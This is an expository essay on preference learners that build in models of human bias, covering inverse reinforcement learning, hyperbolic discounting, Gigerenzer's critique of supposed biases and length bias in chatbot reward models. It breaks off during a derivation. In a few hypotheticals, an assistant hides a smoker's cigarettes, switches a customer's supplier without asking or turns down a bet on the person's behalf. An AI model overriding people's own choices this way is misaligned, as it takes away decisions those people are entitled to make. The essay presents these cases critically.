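# Preference learners with built-in bias models, and how they misread sensible behaviour

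## How a preference learner with a built-in bias works

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from the person's choices. A streaming service that bases suggestions on viewing history uses one, and engineers have proposed similar systems for digital assistants, robots and self-driving cars. Computer scientists mostly call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, the numbers that represent how much a person wants each outcome, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Cognitive scientists use a closely related method called Bayesian inverse planning, and economists have long inferred "revealed preferences" from what people buy.

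Most preference learners are built on the assumption that people choose well, apart from random slips. But many human mistakes are systematic. A person may smoke every day while wishing to quit, or repeatedly leave important tasks until the night before they are due. Some researchers have therefore given the learner a built-in bias model, which specifies in advance the systematic mistake people make. The learner then infers what reward function would lead someone who makes that mistake to choose as they did. This correction brings the inferred reward function closer to what people want if they do make the mistake, but further from it if their behaviour had a good reason that the designers overlooked.

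### From choices to rewards

The usual way to infer a reward function is Bayes' rule. The learner begins with a prior, a probability for each reward function R that it considers. It then observes a person take actions a₁ to aₙ in situations s₁ to sₙ, and updates:

P(R | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The result is a posterior, a new probability for each reward function. Each factor P(a | s, R) is the probability that the person would take that action if R described what they wanted. This probability has to come from a behavioural model, the learner's assumption about how a person's rewards turn into actions, because the record of choices does not contain it. Some papers call this model a planner.

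The standard behavioural model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on. β sets how noisy the person's choices are. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. In between, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q value, and the person's errors follow no other pattern.

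A learner needs a behavioural model to infer anything about a person's preferences from their choices, and different models can lead it to opposite conclusions from the same choices. Suppose a learner considers two reward functions, one in which a vegetarian cafe is worth 1 more to someone than a donut shop and one in which it is worth 1 less. It starts with a 50% probability on each, and β is 1, so a noisily rational person picks the better place 73% of the time. The learner then sees the person eat two lunches at the donut shop and one at the cafe. That record has probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.144 if the person prefers donuts and 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.053 if they prefer the cafe, so the learner's probability that they prefer donuts rises to 73%. If the behavioural model instead assumes that people pick the worse place 73% of the time, the same three lunches lead the learner to a 73%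 probability that the person prefers the cafe. If it assumes that people choose by tossing a coin, the learner stays at 50%.

Assuming noisy rationality does little harm when a person's errors are random, because random errors average out over a long record, but systematic errors accumulate. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of a smoker who regrets smoking. With each further cigarette, a learner that assumes noisy rationality assigns a higher probability to the person wanting to smoke, and it also predicts the next cigarette very well.

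That would hardly matter if prediction were the only aim, but many preference learners are meant to help people get what they want, which can mean acting better than the people did. Christiano argues that research on inferring human goals to control AI systems should pay particular attention to modelling mistakes, and to the difficulty of finding a better policy than the one the system learns from. A policy is a rule that fixes what someone does in each situation.

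### Why the choices cannot reveal the bias by themselves

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that if the behavioural model is left open, data cannot settle both what a person wants and which mistakes the person makes without further assumptions. In their setup, the learner knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state, so it has nothing left to observe. It must split the person's policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which can be any function from reward functions to policies. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

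Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that produces π from R. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever its input, so that p(R) = π for every R. For example, someone who eats at the donut shop every day may love donuts, hate them or not care, and for each of these preferences there is a planner that produces the daily visits.

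A planner that ignores rewards is absurd as psychology, and scientists normally dismiss absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether a preference for simplicity would help, measuring the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. It makes matters worse. Any compatible pair has to contain enough information to generate π, and three degenerate pairs contain hardly anything more:

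- the planner that always gives out π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that grabs the smallest immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed

The last of these is an example of a general trick. Starting with the planner and rewards that correctly describe a person, we can flip the sign of every reward and have the planner flip the signs back before planning. The new pair produces identical behaviour and its program is barely longer, so favouring the simpler pair does not separate what a person wants from its exact opposite.

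The first theorem is certain, but the results about simplicity depend on the programming language used to measure length, and Armstrong and Mindermann claim them only for "reasonable" languages. They also conjecture that the description of a person that most of us would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their grounds for this are qualitative. For example, a full account of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on what people will pay, would have to explain why the pull seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Designers of bias models can understand the problem they face from the first theorem and the sign reversal alone.

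Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inferred rewards. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing that matters, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments removes much of the remaining doubt. Neither fact helps here, because the learner already knows the whole policy. It still lacks what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about rewards or planners that no observation of behaviour could supply. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) explains that a reward function and a planner together contain strictly more information than the policy they produce. Some of the normative assumptions it lists are so ordinary that people rarely state them, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good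 thing.

Noisy rationality is itself a normative assumption, because it treats every departure from the best action as a mistake. A built-in bias model makes a more specific assumption of the same kind, that one regular pattern in behaviour is a mistake. Data can show that the pattern exists and how strong it is, but the designers supply the judgement that it is a mistake rather than something the person wants or has reason to do. People make such judgements about one another all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

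Designers have built models of many different human mistakes into these learners. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) lists learners that allow for short-sightedness, impatience, sensitivity to risk and a wrong idea of how the world responds to one's actions, and warns that choosing the wrong model can lead to arbitrarily bad performance. *What are biases anyway* points out that the word "bias" covers formally different things. For instance, impatience changes the weight of a reward, whereas a false belief changes the outcome the person expects.

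*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models bias in attention, using simulated drivers who consider only some of the objects on the road when they plan. Each driver weighs the usefulness of noticing an object against the effort, and also has a personal tendency to notice or overlook certain kinds of object. A driver with a strong tendency to overlook ice drives across two icy patches and risks sliding into parked cars, even though that driver loses the same 100 points for a crash as any other driver. A learner without the attention model can explain this route only in terms of rewards and noise.

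Banerjee and colleagues held the rewards fixed and inferred the tendencies, the reverse of the usual task. Across 1,000 simulated drivers they recovered the less consequential tendencies, such as overlooking traffic cones, more accurately than the dangerous ones. Noticing a parked car is so useful that this outweighs any tendency to overlook it, so the tendency barely affects the driving. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) examines which situations to put people in so that their behaviour reveals such limits. Other researchers try to learn the whole behavioural model from data instead of choosing one.

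### Hyperbolic discounting and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues built in impatience, and their paper is the clearest worked example of the approach. Their starting point is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward at delay d by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k measures how impatient the person is. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Move both offers 30 days into the future and their values become 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, the person takes the $100 after all. This is a preference reversal: a change of mind between the same two dated rewards merely because time has passed.

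Exponential discounting, the usual assumption in economics and reinforcement learning, multiplies a reward by the same factor γ for every unit of delay. The ratio between the discounted values of two future rewards therefore stays the same as time passes, so the agent doesn't change its choice between them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a proof that no other form of discounting is consistent in this way. Psychologists have found that hyperbolic curves fit people's choices better than exponential ones. Evans and colleagues treat the resulting inconsistency as a bias, though the same curve can also describe a sensible response to an unknown hazard.

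A discount curve alone does not determine behaviour, because a person who plans several steps ahead also needs some expectation of what he or she will do later. Evans and colleagues model two kinds of person. A naive agent expects its future self to weigh the options as it weighs them today, and so makes plans that it later abandons. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts that it will be impatient again when the time comes, and plans around its own future lapses. In the formula for expected utility (Evans and colleagues write "utility" for reward) the two differ by a single term:

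EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The naive agent predicts a′ as if the delay at that point were d + 1. The sophisticated agent predicts a′ with the delay reset to zero, which is how it will choose when it arrives. Both agents then choose their actions by applying the softmax rule of noisy rationality to these discounted values.

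The test world is a small grid of streets with places to eat. One branch of a donut shop is fairly near the starting point. A second branch is beside the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe, and a longer path reaches the cafe without passing that branch. Each place gives an immediate reward on arrival and a delayed reward one step later, so the model can represent the temptation of a donut that is pleasant at once and regrettable soon after.

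An example with made-up numbers shows how the two agents come to act differently. Let k = 1. A donut gives 10 at once and −6 a step later, and the cafe gives 2 at once and 8 a step later, so without discounting the cafe is worth 10 and the donut 4. At the start, the cafe is seven steps away and the donut shop, which is on the way, is six. The discounted values are 2/8 + 8/9 = 1.14 for the cafe and 10/7 − 6/8 = 0.68 for the donut, so the naive agent sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 10 − 6/2 = 7 and the cafe, now one step away, is worth 2/2 + 8/3 = 3.67, so the naive agent goes in for the donut.

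The sophisticated agent foresees this, so it values the short path at 0.68, since that path ends in a donut. If the long path takes nine steps, it is worth 2/10 + 8/11 = 0.93. The nearer donut branch, five steps from the start, is worth 0.81, so the agent takes the long path and eats at the cafe.

Neither walk makes sense to an observer who assumes the walker is rational, because a person who wanted donuts would have gone to the nearer branch, and a person who wanted the cafe would have taken the short path and kept going.

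### Inferring tastes, beliefs and impatience together

Evans and colleagues then used the model to infer five unknowns about a person from their choices: the utility of each restaurant, the person's beliefs about which ones are open, the agent type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount parameter k and the amount of noise. Bayes' rule gives a joint posterior over all five. The priors are uniform over bounded ranges, and the program divides each continuous quantity into a grid of values so that it can evaluate every combination.

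A joint posterior is more informative than five separate estimates because the unknowns constrain one another. If noise did not produce the naive walk, the person is naive and must value the cafe more than the donut shop, or they would not have headed toward it, but not much more, or they would have resisted the donuts. For the sophisticated walk, the cafe's utility must fall within a range that depends on k. A person who valued the cafe very highly could have taken the short path safely, and one who valued it little would have gone straight for a donut.

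A person's beliefs affect what the learner can infer from their choices. If someone takes the long path, where the noodle shop is closed, they might be avoiding temptation, or they might have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. The posterior keeps both explanations, so the more probable it is that the person believed the shop was open, the more probable it is that they like noodles. This prevents an error that Steinhardt and Evans describe in a later post on how such inferences go wrong. In their example, someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, and a learner that assumes full knowledge concludes that the person likes going for walks.

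Evans and colleagues tested their model on three episodes in which the same agent eats at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. Counting visits favours donuts, and so does a model of noisy rationality. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05) that the agent prefers the cafe, because the agent took the long way round on its cafe visit. That detour makes more sense if the agent was avoiding temptation than if it preferred donuts, and temptation can also explain the two donut visits. Without time inconsistency, the model infers a preference for donuts and has to attribute the detour to noise. When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of high noise, the probability that the agent prefers the cafe rose above 0.59.

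To check that these inferences were reasonable, Evans and colleagues compared them with people's. In the first experiment, 120 participants rated explanations for the naive and the sophisticated walk after seeing two earlier episodes that suggested the agent preferred the cafe. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and to avoiding it. In the second experiment, participants saw one walk with no earlier episodes and wrote their own explanations, 31 people for the naive walk and 40 for the sophisticated one. False beliefs and plain preferences (for one donut branch over the other, say) ranked above time inconsistency, both in the participants' answers and in the model. The discounting explanation works only for a narrow range of utilities, so Bayes' rule gives it a lower probability. Participants used the bias as an explanation mainly when they had other reasons to think that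 the agent wanted something else.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54% of them judged that the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues treat this as agreement with the model's 0.59, but it is weak evidence. Their reported interval of 7 points either way already includes an even split, and if each judge gave one yes-or-no answer, the usual formula gives about 14 points. The comparison also sets a share of people against a degree of belief. If every judge had been 59% sure of the cafe and answered accordingly, all 50 would have named it. The experiment does support the claim that many people consider more than the number of visits.

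These experiments tested the model only against human judgement. The agent was a line drawn on a map, so it had no real preferences to check answers against. Evans and colleagues defend using human judgement by arguing that people are good at understanding one another in simple everyday settings, and they call finding a different standard a priority for further work. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that some outside standard was unavoidable. But if people are too quick to attribute a detour to temptation, a model that matches their judgements will make the same mistake and still score well.

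### What remains ambiguous when the bias is right

Even a correct bias model may not be enough to determine the rewards. Skalse and Abate studied identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true reward function, for people who discount hyperbolically. Their running example is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30, with one step between each and a discount rate of k = 1. Before the purchase, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive agent buys. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home without exercising. A sophisticated agent predicts this and doesn't buy the membership.

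A second naive person likes owning the card (+1), is indifferent to exercise (0) and feels worse after it (−2). At the gym, exercising is worth 0 − 2/2 = −1 to this person, and going home is worth 0. Before the purchase, buying the card and then going home is worth 1. These values match the first person's at both decisions, so the two behave identically at any level of noise. But the first person would gain 13 in undiscounted reward by buying the card and using it, and so should be encouraged to exercise, while the second does best to buy the card and not use it. Even if a learner knows the correct discount curve and observes both people forever in this setting, it cannot tell which is which.

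Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal case. In nearly every environment with episodes of limited length, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour leaves the rewards too ambiguous to work out what the same person should do under exponential discounting. The exception is when the two discount curves agree over the first step. This limit is awkward because the bias model is meant to remove the effect of impatience. The theorems cover one environment at a time, and Skalse and Abate cite earlier work in which combining several environments reduced the ambiguity for exponential discounters. The three episodes in the restaurant grid help for a similar reason, since the detour adds information that the donut visits lack.

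### Alice and the unwritten paper

Given these limits, designers need a good reason to build in a bias. Steinhardt and Evans give the best one, using a simulated procrastinator called Alice who has nine days to write a paper. Each day she either works, which lowers her utility by 1, or relaxes, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R for the finished paper, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day of delay. After the deadline she can no longer earn R. The learner watches her day by day and tries to infer R, which represents how much she cares about the paper.

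A perfectly rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or never, since waiting gains her nothing. A learner that assumes she is rational therefore treats each day she relaxes as evidence that R is too small to justify the work. But Alice waits until the ninth day and then writes the paper.

A simplified calculation, which leaves out the tiny penalty, shows how someone who cares can behave like this. Suppose the reward R is 2.5 and arrives the day after the work, and Alice is a naive discounter with k = 1. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off, and the next morning the comparison comes out the same. On the last day she can't put it off any longer, and she works because working is worth 0.25 and doing nothing is worth 0. Any R between 2 and 3 produces this pattern, but if we assumed Alice was rational, we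 would conclude from the first eight days that R is below 1.

Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on Alice's behaviour. The first modelled her as rational apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it on the last day, the model could explain the whole sequence only as heavy noise, so after nine days of observation its estimate of R was back to about where it had started.

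The second learner allowed that Alice might be a hyperbolic discounter, with an unknown k, or might be noisily rational. It never became confident that she did not care, although it also did not discover that she did. This makes a large practical difference, because an assistant with the first learner would have stopped reminding Alice about her paper by day six. Steinhardt and Evans add that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two learners.

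In an earlier version of the example, from slides for a talk by Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, the agent promises to comment on a friend's paper and never does. Both learners infer that helping the friend is worth little, but the one that allows for discounting infers a somewhat higher value because it can attribute part of the inaction to impatience. How much the bias model raises the estimate thus depends on the rest of the behaviour. Alice's case is clearer because she does a burst of work at the last minute.

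Steinhardt and Evans explain why accurate predictions may not show which model is right. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring tasks in order to reach a goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person likes boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that infers the goal correctly but gets a few details of the plan wrong can easily score lower.

More data may not help either. Their example is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. People who still judge that he is addicted, and that he would be better off without an assistant that offers him cigarettes, rely on what they know about addiction from other sources.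 A built-in bias model gives the learner that kind of judgement before it observes Bob.

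## What it means to mislabel a sensible choice

Calling a pattern of choices a bias implies both that people choose this way and that doing so works against them. The psychologist Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, argues that researchers often get one or the other wrong. "Bias bias" is his name for the tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error or no verifiable error.

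A preference learner with a built-in bias model inherits its designers' assumptions about what counts as a bias. It mislabels a choice when it treats the choice as biased even though the choice serves the person well, given what the person knows and can work out. The learner then corrects for a mistake the person didn't make.

### Five explanations for a pattern

A pattern that looks like a bias may be a statistical artefact, a correct response to the person's information, the best use of limited thought, an effect of how the question was asked, or a real mistake. Each explanation calls for a different conclusion about what the person wants.

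In a well-known 1978 study, psychologists probably mistook a statistical artefact for a bias. They asked 39 college students how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes, such as botulism and stroke. The average estimates were too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. Gigerenzer argues that random error alone can produce this pattern through regression toward the mean. When two quantities are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. In a replication with 45 people, researchers also predicted the true numbers from the estimates, and the pattern reversed. For causes that people guessed killed 10 to 100 Americans a year, the true figure was about 50 to 500, as if people underestimated rare risks.

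A learner that builds in the supposed bias can badly misjudge what someone values. Suppose a person reads that a loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and pays $50 to insure against it. Leaving risk aversion aside, they must consider the loss at least as bad as losing $50,000. A learner that assumes people exaggerate small risks tenfold would put that minimum at $5,000. A learner should instead treat errors about risk as noise. If it knows only the true rate of a very rare hazard, it should still expect people's guesses to be too high on average, as they were in both studies. But it should not scale down someone's low estimate, because the low estimates in the replication were mostly too low.

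Other patterns are real, and right given the person's information. Most people think that heads-heads-tails is more likely to turn up in a series of coin tosses than three heads in a row. Gigerenzer, drawing on work by Hahn and Warren, points out that this is true when people watch more than three tosses, as they normally do. Four tosses can come out in 16 ways, of which four contain heads-heads-tails and three contain three heads in a row. Psychologists have called the intuition a fallacy because the two patterns are equally likely in a series of exactly three tosses. In 20 tosses, the chance of seeing three heads followed by a tail is about 75%, and the chance of four heads in a row is about 50%. A bet that pays $100 if the first pattern appears and costs $100 if the second does is therefore worth about $25. If someone pays $10 to take this bet, a learner should infer that they want money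 and have judged the odds well. It would still be a mistake to expect a tail because the last three tosses were heads.

People also save effort by taking the first option that seems good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe someone who hopes to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. Lieder and Griffiths call a way of deciding resource-rational if it makes the best use of a limited mind. Of all the rules of thumb h that a person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

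E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of the time and attention h uses]

where E means the expected value. With made-up numbers, if reading a gamble takes effort worth 50 cents and the best of the five unread gambles would add $2 on average, reading them all costs $2.50 and gains $2, so the person is right to stop. People don't have to do this calculation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have already found good rules for most decisions.

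A learner that ignores the effort of thinking may infer that this person likes something about the second gamble or cares little about money. It should conclude only that the person preferred the second gamble to more searching, not how they would rank the five unread ones. An assistant that can read all seven gambles without effort should still point out a better one. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They offer resource rationality as a way to build models of the mind, not as a new standard for judging decisions, so a learner cannot assume that every shortcut was worth taking.

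Patients are more willing to have an operation if a doctor says that 90% of patients are alive five years later than if the doctor says that 10% are dead. Many behavioural economists call this difference in willingness a bias because the two statements are logically equivalent, but Gigerenzer replies that the wording carries information. In experiments, 80–94% of speakers chose the survival wording when fewer patients would survive without the operation, so a patient can reasonably take that wording as a recommendation to have it. A learner should then infer that the patient wants to live and took the wording as a recommendation.

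Information can't explain every such effect. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Even for the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. A learner that saw only the late-afternoon choices would infer a stronger taste for Mars bars than one that saw only the after-lunch choices. Without a reason to trust one time of day over the other, a learner should record when the person made each choice and treat neither set of choices as the true preference.

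Finally, some patterns are real mistakes. In some energy markets, suppliers sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because paying less for the same energy is better whatever the customer's tastes. A learner should infer that the customer wants to pay less. Errors of reasoning can be just as clear. Gigerenzer reports that only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out a woman's chance of having breast cancer after a positive mammogram when given the figures as conditional probabilities. After they learned to restate the figures as numbers of women, 87% could, so their earlier wrong answers were not evidence of what they wanted for their patients.

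### When a wrong label matters

The opposite of mislabelling a sensible choice is reading a mistake as a preference. A learner would make this error by concluding that Steinhardt and Evans's smoker Bob, who may be in denial about the harm, values smoking. But suppose another smoker, Carol, understands the risks and has decided that the pleasure is worth them. A learner with a built-in model of addiction would infer that she wants to quit, and an assistant that relied on it might hide her cigarettes. If Bob and Carol smoke equally often and on the same occasions, the learner cannot tell from their smoking alone which of them it is watching.

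Some wrong labels don't change the inferred rewards. Bayes' rule uses only the relative probabilities of the observed choices under different reward functions. If the false behavioural model and the true one give the same ratios, the learner reaches the same posterior. For example, an energy customer who overpays would rather pay less, whether they are careless or sensibly refuse to spend an evening comparing tariffs.

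The two explanations lead to different predictions in new situations. If a website lists the final price of every tariff side by side, comparing them takes almost no effort. A learner that attributes the overpaying to the effort of comparing predicts that the customer will now choose the cheapest tariff, while a learner that assumes a fixed degree of carelessness predicts that the overpaying will continue. If the customer is wrongly labelled careless, an assistant might switch their supplier without asking when a list of prices would have been enough.

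A wrong label can do more damage when an assistant overrides the person than when it explains its objection. With the coin bet, a learner that assumes people misunderstand chance still correctly infers that the person wants money. But it may conclude that the bet is worthless, and an assistant that turns it down on the person's behalf costs them about $25 each time. If the assistant explained its objection instead, the person could ignore it and take the bet. Teaching can also fix real mistakes. Gigerenzer cites a two-hour course that raised the share of correct answers to problems like the mammogram one from 10% to 90%, and the students did just as well three months later.

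### Can we find a good reason for anything?

We can probably make any behaviour look rational by appealing to hidden information and the effort of thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this worry precise by showing that, for any behaviour and any rewards, some planner would produce that behaviour from those rewards. Lieder and Griffiths accept that infinitely many mental processes could produce the same behaviour. In their method, researchers state the limits on a person's thinking, derive the best rule under those limits and test its predictions. If the predictions fail, the researchers may revise the limits, which could let them excuse any behaviour unless the revised model has to predict new data.

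Some rational models have failed such tests. Bogacz and colleagues calculated how long people should watch a screen of moving dots before judging which way most of the dots are going, if they want to earn the most points per second. Other researchers found that people took longer than this, although psychologists had more often accused people of deciding too quickly.

We can also remove the supposed reason for a behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes. People tend to accept the default when they decide whether to be organ donors, and one explanation is that this saves effort. Johnson and Goldstein reduced the effort of changing the default to a single mouse click, and the default still had a large influence. Gigerenzer takes this as support for another explanation, that people read the default as a recommendation. We could test that explanation by telling people that a coin toss had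 set the default. A third check is to explain the alleged mistake and see whether the person changes their mind, as the gynaecologists did.

Gigerenzer's best argument is that researchers have seldom shown that the supposed biases harm anyone. He cites a review by Arkes and colleagues of over 100 studies of people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. None showed that anyone could repeatedly exploit such a person. The review also covered hundreds of studies of wording effects and found little evidence that paying attention to wording does people harm. Gigerenzer concedes that this doesn't prove the supposed biases are harmless, and an experiment that only compares answers with a rule of logic would rarely detect harm. Still, designers who build in a bias are claiming that it harms people, so they should have evidence that it does.

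### Is there a true preference underneath?

Infante and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that there may be no bias-free preference to recover. They criticise "preference purification", the practice of treating inconsistent choices as errors and working out what the person would have chosen without those errors. In their view, this assumes that every person contains a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell.

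They imagine Joe, who chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is just like Joe except that he has perfect intelligence, memory and self-control, and all the available information. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he still feels Joe's pull towards the more prominent dish and breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. If we insisted that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, and we would have no reason to say that Joe had it all along.

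*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) defends purification without an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes are consistent with one another. But *The precision fallacy* (Thoma, 2026) argues that even if people ought to be consistent, there may be several equally good ways to become so. Suppose someone keeps changing their mind between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near nature. To be consistent they would have to settle on a ranking, but their present wishes may not determine which one.

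This is a serious problem for a learner that corrects for the effects of context. In one experiment, people's median valuation of a mug was $7.12 when they were selling it and $3.12 when they were choosing between it and money, and neither figure is obviously the true one. The problem is less serious for clear mistakes. Infante and colleagues make an exception for the energy tariffs, and Thoma accepts that some inconsistent preferences misrepresent a person's interests. One solution, which Bernheim and Rangel proposed for welfare economics, is to keep only the rankings that hold in every context and leave the rest open. An ordinary posterior over reward functions does not do this, because it assumes that one of them is true and represents uncertainty only about which one.

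The case for correcting stated preferences is strongest when someone must decide for a person who cannot be asked. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a physician choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to survey questions about medical risks contradict one another. They would prefer an interview in which the patient could reconsider. Since that is no longer possible, they fit a model that includes loss aversion and distorted probabilities to the answers, remove both, and choose the treatment that ranks highest in the corrected model. This assumes that the patient had consistent values, which Infante and colleagues would dispute. But the physician has to choose something, and cannot follow the uncorrected answers because they contradict one another.

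### Do people want longer answers?

Developers of language models face a similar problem with the length of answers. They often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a preference learner called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters tend to favour longer answers. They may simply want more detail, but many developers treat this preference as a bias and remove it by penalising length during training or adjusting scores afterwards.

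Much of the extra length does seem unnecessary. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an experiment in which a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from this kind of training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training doubled one model's average answer from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A method that discourages needless length raised the model's score on the same test from 77.2 to 92.8, with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. But a language model grades that test, so the result is only indirect evidence about what people want.

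A common argument for length correction has a similar weakness. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares chatbots' answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that adjusting the results for length raised their agreement with the Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the model's choices favoured longer answers more than people's votes did, but it cannot show that people favour longer answers more than they should.

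Correcting for a bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using a short correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong answer about as long as the short one. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, penalised length so much that they could prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. This is clearly a mistake, because people who ask for maths help want the right answer.

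In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the training of a small language model. Its answers became shorter but also more overconfident, and it got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither problem appeared when they ran the same training without the penalty. They explain that preference data alone may not show whether raters value a feature or whether it merely accompanies one they value. They reviewed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias rather than shifting it to another feature or making the answers worse.

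A good test has to separate length from detail. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses pairs of answers in which one is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and people preferred the shorter one. These pairs show that people don't always favour length, but a reward model could do well on them just by penalising length, because they exclude every case in which people preferred the longer answer.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closer. In some of its pairs the longer answer adds only filler, and in others the shorter answer is incomplete. Three language models chose the complete answer 88–100% of the time, but they also tended to prefer the padded answers, so they favoured both detail and length for its own sake. Human raters could judge the same pairs. If they chose the complete answers but not the padded ones, their preference for longer answers would be a wish for detail, and a length penalty would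 take away something they want.

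## Hyperbolic discounting or an unknown hazard

The hyperbolic curve that Evans and colleagues treat as a bias, 1/(1 + kt), also describes a perfectly patient person who doubts that a promised reward will arrive. Someone who takes $100 today instead of $110 tomorrow may be impatient, or may doubt that the $110 will come. Correcting for impatience could help an impatient person, but it would push a doubtful person to trust promises that often fail.

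Both people can give identical answers if a researcher asks them about many different delays on a single day. Their choices begin to differ only as time passes.

### How doubt bends the curve

The biologist Peter Sozou published the argument in 1998, and Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, set it out step by step. It starts from the hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that something destroys a promised reward before it arrives. The person who made the promise may go bankrupt, for example, or the person waiting may die. If λ is constant and known, the chance that the reward survives until time t is

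s(t) = exp(−λt)

Someone who cares only about the expected amount should multiply the reward by this chance. That is exponential discounting.

Now suppose the person knows that the hazard is constant but doesn't know how large it is. They should average the survival curves for all possible hazards, giving each curve a weight equal to the probability of that hazard. Sozou's prior is an exponential distribution with mean k, so small hazards are the most probable and large ones are increasingly rare. The average, with λ running from zero to infinity, is

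s(t) = ∫ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) × exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic curve, but k, which measured impatience in the model of Evans and colleagues, is now the average hazard the person expects at the start.

A simpler case with made-up numbers shows why the curve falls steeply and then flattens. Suppose half of all strangers have a 1% chance of breaking a promise on any given day and the other half have a 50% chance. A new promise from a stranger has a 25.5% chance of failing on the first day. Nearly all the unreliable strangers will have broken their promises within ten days, so a promise that has lasted that long has only about a 1% chance of failing on the eleventh day.

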